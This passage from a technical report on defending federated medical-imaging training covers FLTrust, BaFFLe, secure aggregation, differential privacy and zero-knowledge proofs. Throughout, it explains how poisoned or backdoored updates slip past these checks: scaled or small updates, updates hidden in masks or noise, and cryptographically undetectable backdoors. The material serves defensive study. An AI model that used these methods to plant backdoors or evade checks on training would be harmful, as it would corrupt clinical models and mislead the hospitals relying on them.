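With ten cases, a model that detects half of such tumours will still find six or more by chance in 38% of test sets. Raising the alarm at six or fewer cuts the chance of missing this fall in detection from 38% to 17%, but a sound model then triggers a false alarm in 1.3% of subgroup tests. A consortium that tests 50 subgroups should therefore expect at least one false alarm in about half of its testing rounds.

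Local validation makes the samples even smaller. If five hospitals have two of the ten cases each, none can conclude anything alone. But they can report how many cases of each subtype they tested and how many the model got right, and the coordinator can add up the counts.

Testers also have to think of a subgroup before they can check it. Diagnosis, age group and make of scanner are obvious choices, but testers don't know to check for an attacker's secret trigger. If the test misses the backdoor, it can only be noticed through monitoring after release.

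### FLTrust: a trusted dataset on the server

The tests described so far evaluate a model after the server has combined the updates. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses a central dataset before that step to decide how much each update should count.

1. The server holds a small, clean set of labelled cases, the root dataset. In each round, it trains a copy of the shared model on these cases, which gives it an update of its own, $\Delta_0$.
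2. It gives each site a trust score, the cosine similarity between the site's update and its own. Negative values become zero: $T_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$.
3. It rescales every site's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose the five updates in the screening example come from five sites, and the server's own update is (0.10, 0.02). The reversed update gets a trust score of 0 and is excluded. The update multiplied by ten still scores 1.00, but the server scales it down to normal length, which makes it harmless. The small corrupted update scores 0.98 and receives 29% of the weight, while the update from the honest hospital with unusual patients scores 0.38 and receives 11%.

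In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 30 to 100 participants, 20% of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. One task was to classify tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The table shows the share of test images that the model misclassified.

| Attack | Averaging | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Flipped labels | 12% | 13% | 12% |
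| Designed against the median and trimmed mean | 64% | 44% | 13% |
| Designed against FLTrust | 14% | 47% | 13% |

FLTrust also stopped a backdoor in the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack succeeded on 100% of images with the trigger under averaging, 96% under the median and 2% under FLTrust. But the attackers relied on greatly enlarged updates, and FLTrust's rescaling removes that advantage. In the wider comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, FLTrust did much worse against targeted attacks.

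The method depends on the root dataset resembling the participants' data. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the root dataset from a single tissue class. An even mix of the eight classes would take 12.5% from each.

| Share of root data from one class | Errors, no attack | Errors, attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 11% | 14% |
| 60% | 13% | 89% |
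| 100% | 89% | 89% |

At 60%, the model looks almost normal until someone attacks it. A consortium could therefore use an unsuitable root dataset for months without seeing any sign that it had lost its protection.

Cao and colleagues admit that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset itself is poisoned, and suggest that the operator's employees create and label the examples. That is easy for handwritten digits, but in a hospital consortium the examples would probably come from the leading member, and any labelling error in them would become part of the standard for judging the other members' updates.

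Later research has focused on the need for a clean root dataset on the server. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that FLTrust may distrust honest updates simply because a site's data differ from the root dataset. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that requiring this dataset limits practical use. It describes an earlier design in which a third party holds the dataset and audits the updates, but notes that in practice the third party's data also differ from the participants' own.

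In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to poison even without a defence, and that 40% used simplistic attacks. Such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. FLTrust was tested more thoroughly, on six datasets and against an attack designed to defeat it. But Cao and colleagues varied the number of participants only on MNIST, from 50 to 400, so this is weak evidence of how FLTrust would perform in a consortium of five.

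### BaFFLe: participants vote on the new model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), participants test the shared model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The paper assigns this testing to participants because an attacker cannot see the others' data and so cannot easily prepare a model that passes every test.

1. The server sends the new model to a group of validators, together with the last 21 models that passed.
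2. Each validator runs all of them on its own labelled cases. For every class, it calculates how two error rates changed from each model to the next: how often the model missed cases of that class, and how often it wrongly assigned other cases to it.
3. The validator compares the latest change with the earlier ones. If it is more of an outlier than recent changes were on average, the validator votes to reject the model.
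4. If the number of votes to reject reaches a fixed quorum, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

In the main experiment, 100 participants trained a model to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and one attacker used model replacement to make it label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the validators had such pictures. Ten validators voted in each round, with a quorum of five. They caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of sound models. When only the server tested the models, using its smaller share of the data, it also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of sound models.

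Andreina and colleagues then let the attacker adjust each update until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The validators and the server together still caught all of these attacks, while the server alone missed a third of them in two of three settings. Each experiment included too few attacks to rule out a miss rate of 10%.

The results depend on how many past models the validators receive. On a second task, which used handwritten characters, the validators missed every attack with a history based on 10 earlier changes and none with a history based on 20. On the photographs, a history of 30 was too long in some settings, and the validators missed up to 60% of attacks. A consortium would have to find the right length by staging attacks on its own model.

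Votes can also be false. A malicious validator can approve a poisoned model or reject a sound one, and honest validators can miss a backdoor that barely affects their own cases. Let $n$ be the number of validators, $m$ the number of liars, and $\rho$ the share of honest validators who fail to notice a poisoned model. For the honest votes against such a model to outnumber the liars, the consortium needs

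$$(1-\rho)(n-m) > m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m < \frac{(1-\rho)\,n}{2-\rho}.$$

In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues observed, about half the validators misjudged the model. At that rate ($\rho = 0.5$), a group of ten validators can tolerate three liars, and a group of five can tolerate one. In the group of five, two of the four honest validators would notice a poisoned model, so the quorum for rejecting it would have to be two. One liar and one honest mistake would then be enough to discard a good round.

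*CrowdGuard* (2022), a later defence, criticises BaFFLe for needing a run of clean rounds before it can start, relying on thresholds set by trial and error, and discarding every participant's work when it rejects a model. It also objects that BaFFLe assumes a backdoor will change the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, which a careful attacker may avoid.

BaFFLe's need for a history of earlier models is a serious problem for hospitals. Andreina and colleagues turned the test on only once the model had begun to stabilise, after 500 rounds or more. Raggio and colleagues trained their brain-scan model for only 20 rounds, too few to fill the history. Also, if a member sends a corrupted update in every round, BaFFLe can reject every model, and training stops until someone identifies that member.

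BaFFLe looks for sudden changes, such as those produced by model replacement. A small malicious change in each round would be harder to detect, because validators compare each new model with previously accepted ones, which would already contain the earlier changes. Like other comparisons with the past, the vote also misses faults present since the first round. To find those, a consortium needs to check the level of each site's scores, as the glioblastoma team eventually did, as well as changes in them.

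### Backdoors that no test can find

Testing on more cases and more carefully chosen subgroups will find many errors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then tells paying customers which low-order digits of the requested amount to change so that the model approves the loan.

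They give two kinds of proof, which differ in what the bank may examine.

The first mechanism works on any model, but it assumes the bank can only submit inputs and look at the answers. It responds to a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The two models would therefore have the same accuracy on a validation set of any feasible size. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption secure websites also rely on.

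In the second, the company uses the agreed data and training method but secretly rigs the random numbers that go into the model. The bank can then inspect every parameter and all the training data and still not be able to tell the altered model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model: those based on random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave functions of the input, and neural networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

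In both cases, the attacker trains the whole model and hands it over. In a consortium, the coordinating server or an outside contractor fits that description better than a hospital whose update the server averages with four others. A single site can come close to that position by using model replacement near the end of training, but the proofs do not cover a model that the server has mixed with honest updates. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor based on signatures can survive further training.

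Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an insider who can only tamper with training labels cannot plant a trigger rule that is practically impossible to work out. If ordinary training can learn the rule from poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a consortium that does not suspect a backdoor will not have them. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the parameters directly, as in model poisoning.

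Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without finding it, if the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. A simpler precaution against rigged random numbers is for several members to generate the numbers jointly, using a protocol that gives truly random results as long as at least one member is honest.

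## Why privacy protections hide a corrupted update and its source

Many consortia keep individual updates from the server to protect patients' privacy, which rules out the median, Krum, FLTrust and update screening.

### What an update reveals about patients

Besides poisoning their brain-scan model, Raggio and colleagues tested whether the coordinating server could tell if a hospital had trained on a particular patient's scans, which is called membership inference. Membership can reveal medical information, since a patient in a radiotherapy dataset probably has a tumour.

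The attack works as follows.

1. The server takes a patient's MRI and CT scans and calculates how training on them would change the shared model.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between that change and each hospital's actual update.
3. It compares the target hospital's similarity with the other hospitals'. If the target's is much higher, that hospital probably trained on the scans.

The researchers measured the attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a scan from the training data a higher score than a scan from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. At the four training hospitals, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. With secure aggregation, the AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at centres A to D, and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

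Raggio and colleagues count all four values as near random, but 0.23 is as far from random guessing (0.5) as 0.77 is. An attacker who knew that centre A's scores were inverted could reverse them. Centre A had only 15 patients, so the low value may be due to chance.

The attacker in this test already had the patient's original scans, so the result is an upper limit. An outside company running the server would rarely have them, but a coordinating hospital that had treated the same patient might. The researchers also tried to reconstruct scans from the updates alone and recovered only the rough shape of a head, even though they made this easier by training on one image at a time.

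Cosine similarity is also a standard measure for screening updates for corruption. A server that can do this screening can therefore run this attack too. If a consortium hides the updates to block the attack, the server can no longer screen them.

### How masks hide each update

Secure aggregation in this test follows the design in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016). Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up all the messages.

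Suppose sites 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 0.10, 0.12 and −1.00 for one parameter. Sites 1 and 2 share the mask 5, sites 1 and 3 share −2, and sites 2 and 3 share 7. The lower-numbered site in each pair adds the mask.

| Site | True update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | +5 − 2 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −5 + 7 | 2.12 |
| 3 | −1.00 | +2 − 7 | −6.00 |
| Sum | −0.78 | 0 | −0.78 |

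The server calculates that the updates add up to −0.78, divides by three and lowers the parameter by 0.26. It cannot determine which site caused the fall. The masks happen to make site 3's message the most extreme. The same three messages would arrive if site 1 had the update of −1.00 and site 3 had 0.10, with masks of 4.10, 2.00 and −6.10.

In practice, the protocol uses whole numbers in a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, and it draws the masks evenly from the whole range. Each message on its own then looks like a random number, as *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains. Each pair of sites agrees on a short secret and uses it to generate the same long list of masks, so the sites don't have to exchange millions of them.

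If site 3 loses its connection after the others have sent their messages, the server has 3.10 + 2.12 = 5.22 instead of 0.22, because the masks shared with site 3 no longer cancel. To allow for this, each site splits its secret into shares and gives one to every other site. If enough of the remaining sites send their shares to the server, it can rebuild the missing masks and subtract them.

A dishonest server could abuse this repair by claiming that site 3 had dropped out even though its message had arrived, then rebuilding the masks and uncovering the −1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each site add a second mask of its own. The other sites will help the server remove either a site's shared masks or its second mask, but never both.

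The protocol adds little data traffic for a small consortium. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each of 1,024 phones training a model with about a million parameters would send 1.73 times as much data as without masks. Their formula implies that each of five hospitals training the brain-scan model, which has 26.8 million parameters, would send about 1.19 times as much.

However, summing updates from only a few sites hides little from the members. Every participant receives the new shared model and can work out the total update from it. In a consortium of two, each site can subtract its own update to recover the other's. With three members, two can cooperate to recover the third's update.

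### Which checks survive

Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted in 2018 that secure aggregation makes their backdoor attack easier, because the server can neither spot an unusual update nor trace it to its sender. Checks on the combined model still work.

| Check | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|
| Length or cosine similarity of one site's update | Lost |
| Comparison with the same site's earlier updates | Lost |
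| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, FLTrust | Lost |
| Tracing a bad round to the site that caused it | Lost |
| Clipping individual updates | Each site can clip its own, but the server cannot confirm it |
| Length and direction of the combined update | Available, but diluted by the honest sites |
| Tests of the shared model on held-out data, including votes | Available |
| Each site's score on its own patients | Available, if sites report honestly |

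The dilution matters most for small corrupted updates. If four of five sites send about 0.10 and the fifth sends −0.10, the average is 0.06 instead of 0.10, and ordinary rounds may vary by that much. Testing on held-out data may not be possible either, because the server may not have a validation set, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out. A consortium can use an outside hospital's cases instead, as the glioblastoma federation did.

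Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to protect against a server that tries to read individual updates, and they assumed that all participants follow the rules. The protocol does not enforce a cap on each site's update. If five sites may each contribute between −1 and 1, the protocol needs a number range that can hold a sum between −5 and 5. A dishonest site can therefore send 5, and the masks hide it. That is five times the permitted maximum, which is the factor model replacement needs among five equal sites.

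Raggio and colleagues recommend both secure aggregation and the median, and call them complementary, but they tested the two separately. A server that receives only the sum of the updates cannot compute their median. A consortium therefore has to choose between the standard versions, unless it adds proofs or protected hardware that can check updates without revealing them.

### Differential privacy limits an update and hides it

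Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but not the shared model. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) points out that a participant that follows the protocol exactly can still learn about other sites' data by studying the model it receives each round.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a site's messages or from the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

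$$P[M(D) \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean stronger privacy. Apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$, one patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but can multiply it by up to 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and by up to 20 when $\varepsilon = 3$. A consortium can also protect a whole site's data, in which case $D$ and $D'$ differ by one site's entire dataset.

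To meet the definition, the software caps how much any one record or site can change the model, then adds random noise large enough to mask a change of that size.

The cap is the same operation as norm clipping, so it also limits how far a mislabelled record or a faulty site can push the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy for whole participants partly mitigated their attack but lowered the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

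The noise makes a corrupted update harder to find. The five updates from earlier were −1.00, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. If each site caps the size of its update at 0.15, the corrupted one becomes −0.15, which still stands out clearly from the other four. If each site then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.30, the corrupted value is less than one standard deviation (0.25) below the honest average. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest updates would catch it about 7% of the time.

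The server could average each site's updates over many rounds to reduce the noise. After 25 rounds, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.06, and the same kind of threshold would have a 97% chance of catching a site that sent −0.15 every round. But a longer training run needs more noise per round for the same overall privacy. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula in which the noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A run of 100 rounds would need a standard deviation of 0.60 per round, and averaging over all 100 would bring it back to 0.06, so training for longer does not make the corrupted site easier to find.

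In a large model, an attacker can also hide a harmful change in the noise. Suppose a model has ten million parameters, each site caps its update at a length of 1, and the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise then has a length of about 63, so every honest update reaches the server with about that length. An attacker can leave out the noise and send a harmful change of length 63, which passes any check on length. Comparing the directions of updates helps little unless the change directly opposes the honest updates, because the noise makes any two sites' updates almost perpendicular.

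Noise also reduces accuracy. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured this on Texas100, a public benchmark built from hospital records. Moderate noise left some membership leakage, and the setting that stopped the leakage lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

### The combined price of privacy and robustness

Allouah and colleagues proved how much error a consortium must accept if it wants both protections. They consider $N$ sites with $m$ records each, of which up to $f$ may be corrupted, and a model with $d$ parameters. For any training method that keeps each honest site's messages differentially private,

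$$\text{error} \geq \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{d}{N(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{N(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f\zeta^2}{N}\right)$$

The first term is the error from requiring privacy alone, the middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness, and the last is the error from requiring robustness alone. The last term has the same form as the bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved, with $\zeta^2$ again measuring heterogeneity. Because $\tilde\Omega$ omits constants and logarithmic factors, the formula shows how the error changes but does not predict a model's accuracy.

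Moving from $\varepsilon = 2$ to $\varepsilon = 1$ quadruples the first two terms. Each site would need twice as many records to offset the increase.

*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) restates the middle term as a limit on corrupted participants. For a fixed error, the share that a system can tolerate is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If that term were the only constraint, a consortium that could tolerate one corrupted site in five at $\varepsilon = 2$ could tolerate only one in twenty at $\varepsilon = 1$.

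For most neural networks, however, the first term is larger than the middle one by a large factor, $d/f$. With one corrupted site, this factor is 69 for a model with 69 parameters and 26.8 million for the brain-scan model. Combining the two protections can therefore add very little error compared with the error from privacy alone, provided the combining rule handles noise well. The guarantees for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term, which makes it at least as large as the first.

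The theorem assumes that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about patients, so each site has to protect its own messages. It also assumes that fewer than half the sites are corrupted. The proof uses a simple task, estimating an average. The full bound requires very strong privacy, so for ten sites with 1,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.02, whereas *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* gives 1 to 3 as typical for hospital consortia. A separate proof of the middle term needs only $\varepsilon$ below 1, along with conditions on $\delta$ and the error.

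Allouah and colleagues also found a rule, SMEA, that comes close to the bound when the error function has a single valley, as in logistic regression. SMEA compares every possible group of $N - f$ sites, picks the one whose updates vary least along the direction in which they vary most, and averages those updates. With the five noise-free updates above and $f = 1$, it drops −1.00 and returns 0.10.

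The stated computing cost of SMEA grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and its largest test used a logistic regression with 69 parameters and seven participants. The cost is less of an obstacle for five hospitals, because there are only five groups of four to compare and the spread within each can be calculated from a 4 × 4 table of inner products, however large the model is. SMEA limits the damage from a corrupted update but does not reliably identify its sender in the noise.

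The conflict also depends on whom the sites trust. If they let the server see readable updates, it can screen and combine them, then add noise only to the result. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness can support each other in that case. Kuehne-Schlinkert argues that small industrial consortia already trust their server, which operates under contracts and audits.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes a compromise called CafCor. Each pair of sites uses a shared secret to generate noise that cancels in the sum, much as the masks do. Each site also adds independent noise, but less than it would need alone. The server still receives noisy individual updates, so it repeatedly lowers the weight of those that lie furthest out along the direction of greatest spread. Lowering a site's weight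 leaves some of the noise it shares with other sites uncancelled.

When few sites are corrupted, CafCor's accuracy provably comes close to what a trusted server could achieve. The experiments used only small pictures of digits and clothing, so CafCor's value for medical models is untested.

### What the law forbids and what institutions avoid

When a site's updates look suspicious, someone has to check its records, but institutions often say privacy law prevents this. The main laws are HIPAA, which protects health information in the United States, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data in the European Union. The European Health Data Space will add rules for the reuse of health records.

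The first question under the GDPR is whether an update is personal data. Casaletto and colleagues explain that data count as identifiable if someone has, and is reasonably likely to use, a means of identifying a person, but not if identification would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk is insignificant. The membership-inference experiment supports both answers, since the server could recognise patients in the updates, but only because it already had their scans.

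*TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that updates are anonymous and calls for a technical and legal analysis of each system. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) similarly advises organisations to add other privacy techniques if their risk assessment shows that updates could expose people. Neither document bans a coordinator from examining updates.

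Liability gives consortia a stronger reason to hide each site's updates. When institutions jointly decide how to process personal data, each can be held fully responsible for harm caused by another, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible itself. Casaletto and colleagues therefore advise consortia to ensure that the central server never receives personal data, so that each site answers only for its own processing. This advice is legally sensible, but it can leave the coordinator without the updates it needs to screen for corruption.

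According to Abtahi and colleagues, HIPAA lets institutions use patient records for their own operations, or for research under conditions such as ethics approval, de-identification and data-use agreements. The GDPR permits some processing for security and public health, but restricts automated analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects on people. Most institutions still avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

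Abtahi and colleagues call the remaining difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". An institution would have to set up a formal monitoring procedure, document its legitimate interest and avoid discriminating against patients. They were writing about searching many records for fake patients, not inspecting model updates, and they say their reading of the law is not legal advice. But a hospital looking for mislabelled training records would face much the same requirements.

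The European Health Data Space does not yet settle whether a consortium may investigate another member's records. *Regulation 2025/327* (EU Monitor, 2025) says that the regulation entered into force in March 2025 but generally applies from 26 March 2027, with some parts following in March 2029. Researchers and other users will then need permits and will work with the data in secure computing environments, according to *Preparing for the European Health Data Space* (JD Supra). SPMS (2025), the digital agency of Portugal's health service, notes that Article 73 restricts access to authorised people and to the purposes in the regulation. Those purposes include patient safety and research, but a consortium cannot assume that a permit to train a model also covers such an investigation.

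The table sorts the possible checks by what they require. It is based on these sources' accounts of the law, and the details vary by country and contract.

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A hospital examines its own training records | A lawful purpose, such as operations or security, and a documented procedure |
| A hospital reports error counts to the coordinator | Figures that identify nobody, which can be a problem for very rare diseases |
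| The coordinator examines one site's updates | An assessment of what the updates could reveal, and protection if they could expose patients |
| Another institution reads the patient records | A legal basis for access, often with ethics approval, de-identification, a data-use agreement or a permit |

The first two checks keep patient records inside the hospital that already holds them. A consortium can write these checks into its member agreement before training starts, with a deadline for the hospital's reply, so that it does not have to wait for lawyers to negotiate access after a suspicious result.

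## Checking updates that must stay private

When updates are masked, the coordinator does not know which hospital to ask to check its records. Several methods restore part of that knowledge, ranging from summing updates within groups of sites, which allows the fewest checks, to having an inspector read every update, which allows the most.

### Adding up the sites in groups

A consortium can divide its sites into small groups, run the masking protocol separately in each, and let the server compare the group averages. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) describes such a design, in which the groups are random and the server applies a rule such as the median to their averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that this kind of grouping, or bucketing, suits secure aggregation because the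 robust rule needs only each group's sum.

Take 20 sites in five groups of four. Nineteen sites send 0.10 for some parameter and one sends −1.00. Four groups then average 0.10, and the group with the bad site averages

$$\frac{3 \times 0.10 - 1.00}{4} = -0.175$$

The median of the five averages is 0.10, whereas a plain average over all 20 sites would be 0.045. The group that stands out also narrows the source of the bad update to four sites. In the next round, the server can put these four into different groups. If the site sends a similar update again, the group that stands out will contain only one of the four. With random regrouping instead, the chance of identifying the site after two rounds is 58%.

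Small corrupted updates are harder to detect in group averages. Averaging updates from four sites divides the bad site's deviation by four but reduces ordinary variation only by about half, so the bad site stands out about half as clearly as it would alone. Leaving out its group also removes three honest sites.

Summing updates in groups of four, rather than across all 20 sites, gives each site less privacy. To isolate one site's update from the sum, the server would need the help of only three other sites instead of 19. The sum also resembles each update more closely. If all updates are equally long and unrelated in direction, the cosine similarity between one update and the sum rises from 0.22 to 0.50. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) explains that smaller groups reduce privacy, while larger ones make it easier for an attacker to hide.

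Regrouping can reveal more about individual updates than it seems to. The clustering design regroups the sites several times within one round. If the sites keep the same updates throughout, five groupings give the server 25 group sums, which can be enough to work out all 20 updates. It is safer to regroup only between rounds, after the updates have changed.

*Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) analyses another risk, lost connections. If three of a group's four members drop out, the group's sum is the remaining member's update. If each site had a 5% chance of dropping out in each round, this would happen to at least one of the five groups in about 21% of 100-round training runs. The software should therefore refuse to unmask a group with too few members left.

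A median needs at least three groups, so even groups of two require six sites. In a group of two, the server needs only one member's help to read the other's update.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden number has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce a cap on the size of updates that the server cannot read.

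The site first commits to its update. For each parameter's change $w_i$, it picks a random number $r_i$ and publishes

$$C_i = g^{w_i}\,h^{r_i}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover the exponents from a result. The commitment $C_i$ hides $w_i$, and the site cannot later claim that the commitment contained a different number. Multiplying the commitments of several sites adds their exponents. If the $r_i$ are masks whose sum the server can learn, the server can recover the sum of the updates without opening any single commitment.

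The site then proves that the committed number is within the permitted range. Suppose the range is 0 to 15. The site commits to four binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up the committed number. It cannot do this for 1,000, which needs ten digits. To check these claims, the verifier sets a random challenge that a cheating site would almost certainly fail. Fresh random numbers keep the site's answer from revealing anything about the digits. In practice, the software derives the challenge from the commitments, so the site can send everything in one message.

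A round in RoFL goes as follows.

1. The server announces the cap, and each honest site clips its update to fit.
2. Each site rounds its changes to small whole numbers and commits to them and to their squares.
3. It proves that each change is in range, that the squares are correct, and that their sum is below the square of the cap.
4. The server checks the proofs and flags any site whose proof fails.
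5. It combines the commitments and removes the masks from the total.

The range check in step 3 is needed because the arithmetic wraps around. Without the check, a site could choose a huge number whose square wraps around to a small one.

The members have to trust the server to enforce the cap, but they don't have to trust it to keep their updates secret. The overhead is high. Lycklama and colleagues trained an image model with about 273,000 parameters at 48 simulated sites.

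| Protection | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | 21 seconds | 86% |
| Cap on the update's length | 2,250 seconds (extrapolated) | 85% |
| The same cap on compressed updates | 208 seconds | 82% |
| Cap on each parameter, checked on a random sample | 131 seconds | 85% |

The random sample can be small because the server chooses it after the sites have committed. If an attack pushes at least 0.5% of the parameters over the cap, checking about 3,700 parameters misses it less than once in 100 million attempts, however large the model is. But the check would probably miss an attacker who put an enormous value into a single parameter.

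For a model with 262,000 parameters, one site needed 157 seconds to prove that its update was within the length cap, and its upload grew 72-fold to 75 MB. Lycklama and colleagues found that proof time and upload size both rise in proportion to the model's size. For the brain-scan model, which has 26.8 million parameters, each hospital would need about four and a half hours per round on similar hardware and would upload nearly 8 GB.

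The proofs make model replacement much harder. In the digit task, a cap of 4 stopped an attacker from planting a backdoor in one round. Stopping an attacker who used a newer method and attacked in every round required a cap of 1, which hardly reduced the model's accuracy. These backdoors used common inputs. Lycklama and colleagues found caps of limited use against backdoors on rare inputs, which fits the earlier dispute over clipping.

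### Sites that check one another's proofs

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the sites share the work of checking. Each site splits its update and its proof into secret shares and gives one to every other site. For example, a site can hide the number 10 from any single holder by drawing a random line through 10 at $x = 0$, such as $10 + 3x$, and handing out its values at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, which are 13, 16, 19 and 22. One share reveals nothing, but any two determine the line. If one holder reports a false value, the other three still lie on a line, so the error can be identified.

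The sites check the proof on their shares, and the server combines their results. The sites then add up only the shares of accepted updates. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues criticise RoFL because one invalid update prevents the masks from cancelling and spoils the round. This is a serious weakness when the participants are thousands of anonymous phones, but a consortium can exclude the flagged member and repeat the round.

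EIFFeL can enforce rules other than a cap on update length. Its tests included rules based on cosine similarity with the previous round's combined update and on distance from an update the server trained on public data. Each rule must work on one update at a time, so EIFFeL can't use the median or Krum.

As stated, the theorem also requires the number of malicious sites to be below $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. A system therefore needs at least seven sites to tolerate one malicious site.

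With 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates of 1,000 numbers. An image model with 273,000 parameters was too large, so the researchers compressed its updates to 10,000 numbers. A round then took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB of data per participant, and accuracy fell by about 7%.

### A valid proof from bad data

A hospital that exports glucose in the wrong unit may still produce an update of ordinary length and direction, so it can truthfully prove that it obeys the rule. An attacker can do the same with a small backdoor update that stays under the cap. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that their total can include updates from malicious sites if those updates are well formed.

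*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists correct execution of a training step among the things a site can prove. Such a proof would stop an attacker from writing arbitrary numbers into an update. But correct training on mislabelled scans still produces a corrupted update, and no calculation on the update can prove that a radiologist labelled the scans correctly.

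### Robust rules on encrypted updates

To use Krum or a trimmed mean, the server has to compare the sites' updates with one another. Homomorphic encryption lets it calculate with encrypted numbers. Partially homomorphic encryption supports only simple operations such as addition. Fully homomorphic encryption supports any calculation but is at least 85 times slower than the partial kind, according to *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

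ByzSFL avoids the slower kind by moving work to the sites. Each site calculates its own trust score under FLTrust and proves that it did so correctly. Fan and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than existing systems. The method still needs a clean dataset on the server. Each site also needs the server's reference update to calculate its score, and an attacker can imitate that update.

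*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust with fully homomorphic encryption. It uses two or more servers, and all of them must take part to decrypt anything.

1. The servers jointly create a secret multiplier $r$ that none of them knows.
2. Each site multiplies its update by $r$ in encrypted form, splits the result into parts, and sends one part to each server. It also publishes commitments to its update.
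3. For Krum, each server calculates the squared differences between the encrypted updates.
4. The servers check one another's results against the commitments. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the key and the round stops.
5. Otherwise they decrypt the disguised differences and finish the selection with ordinary arithmetic.

The multiplier does not change the ranking. If $r = 7$, every Krum score is 49 times as large, so the same update still has the lowest score.

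Kasyap and colleagues measured the data traffic for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers.

| Rule | 10 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on length | 5 MB | 5 MB |
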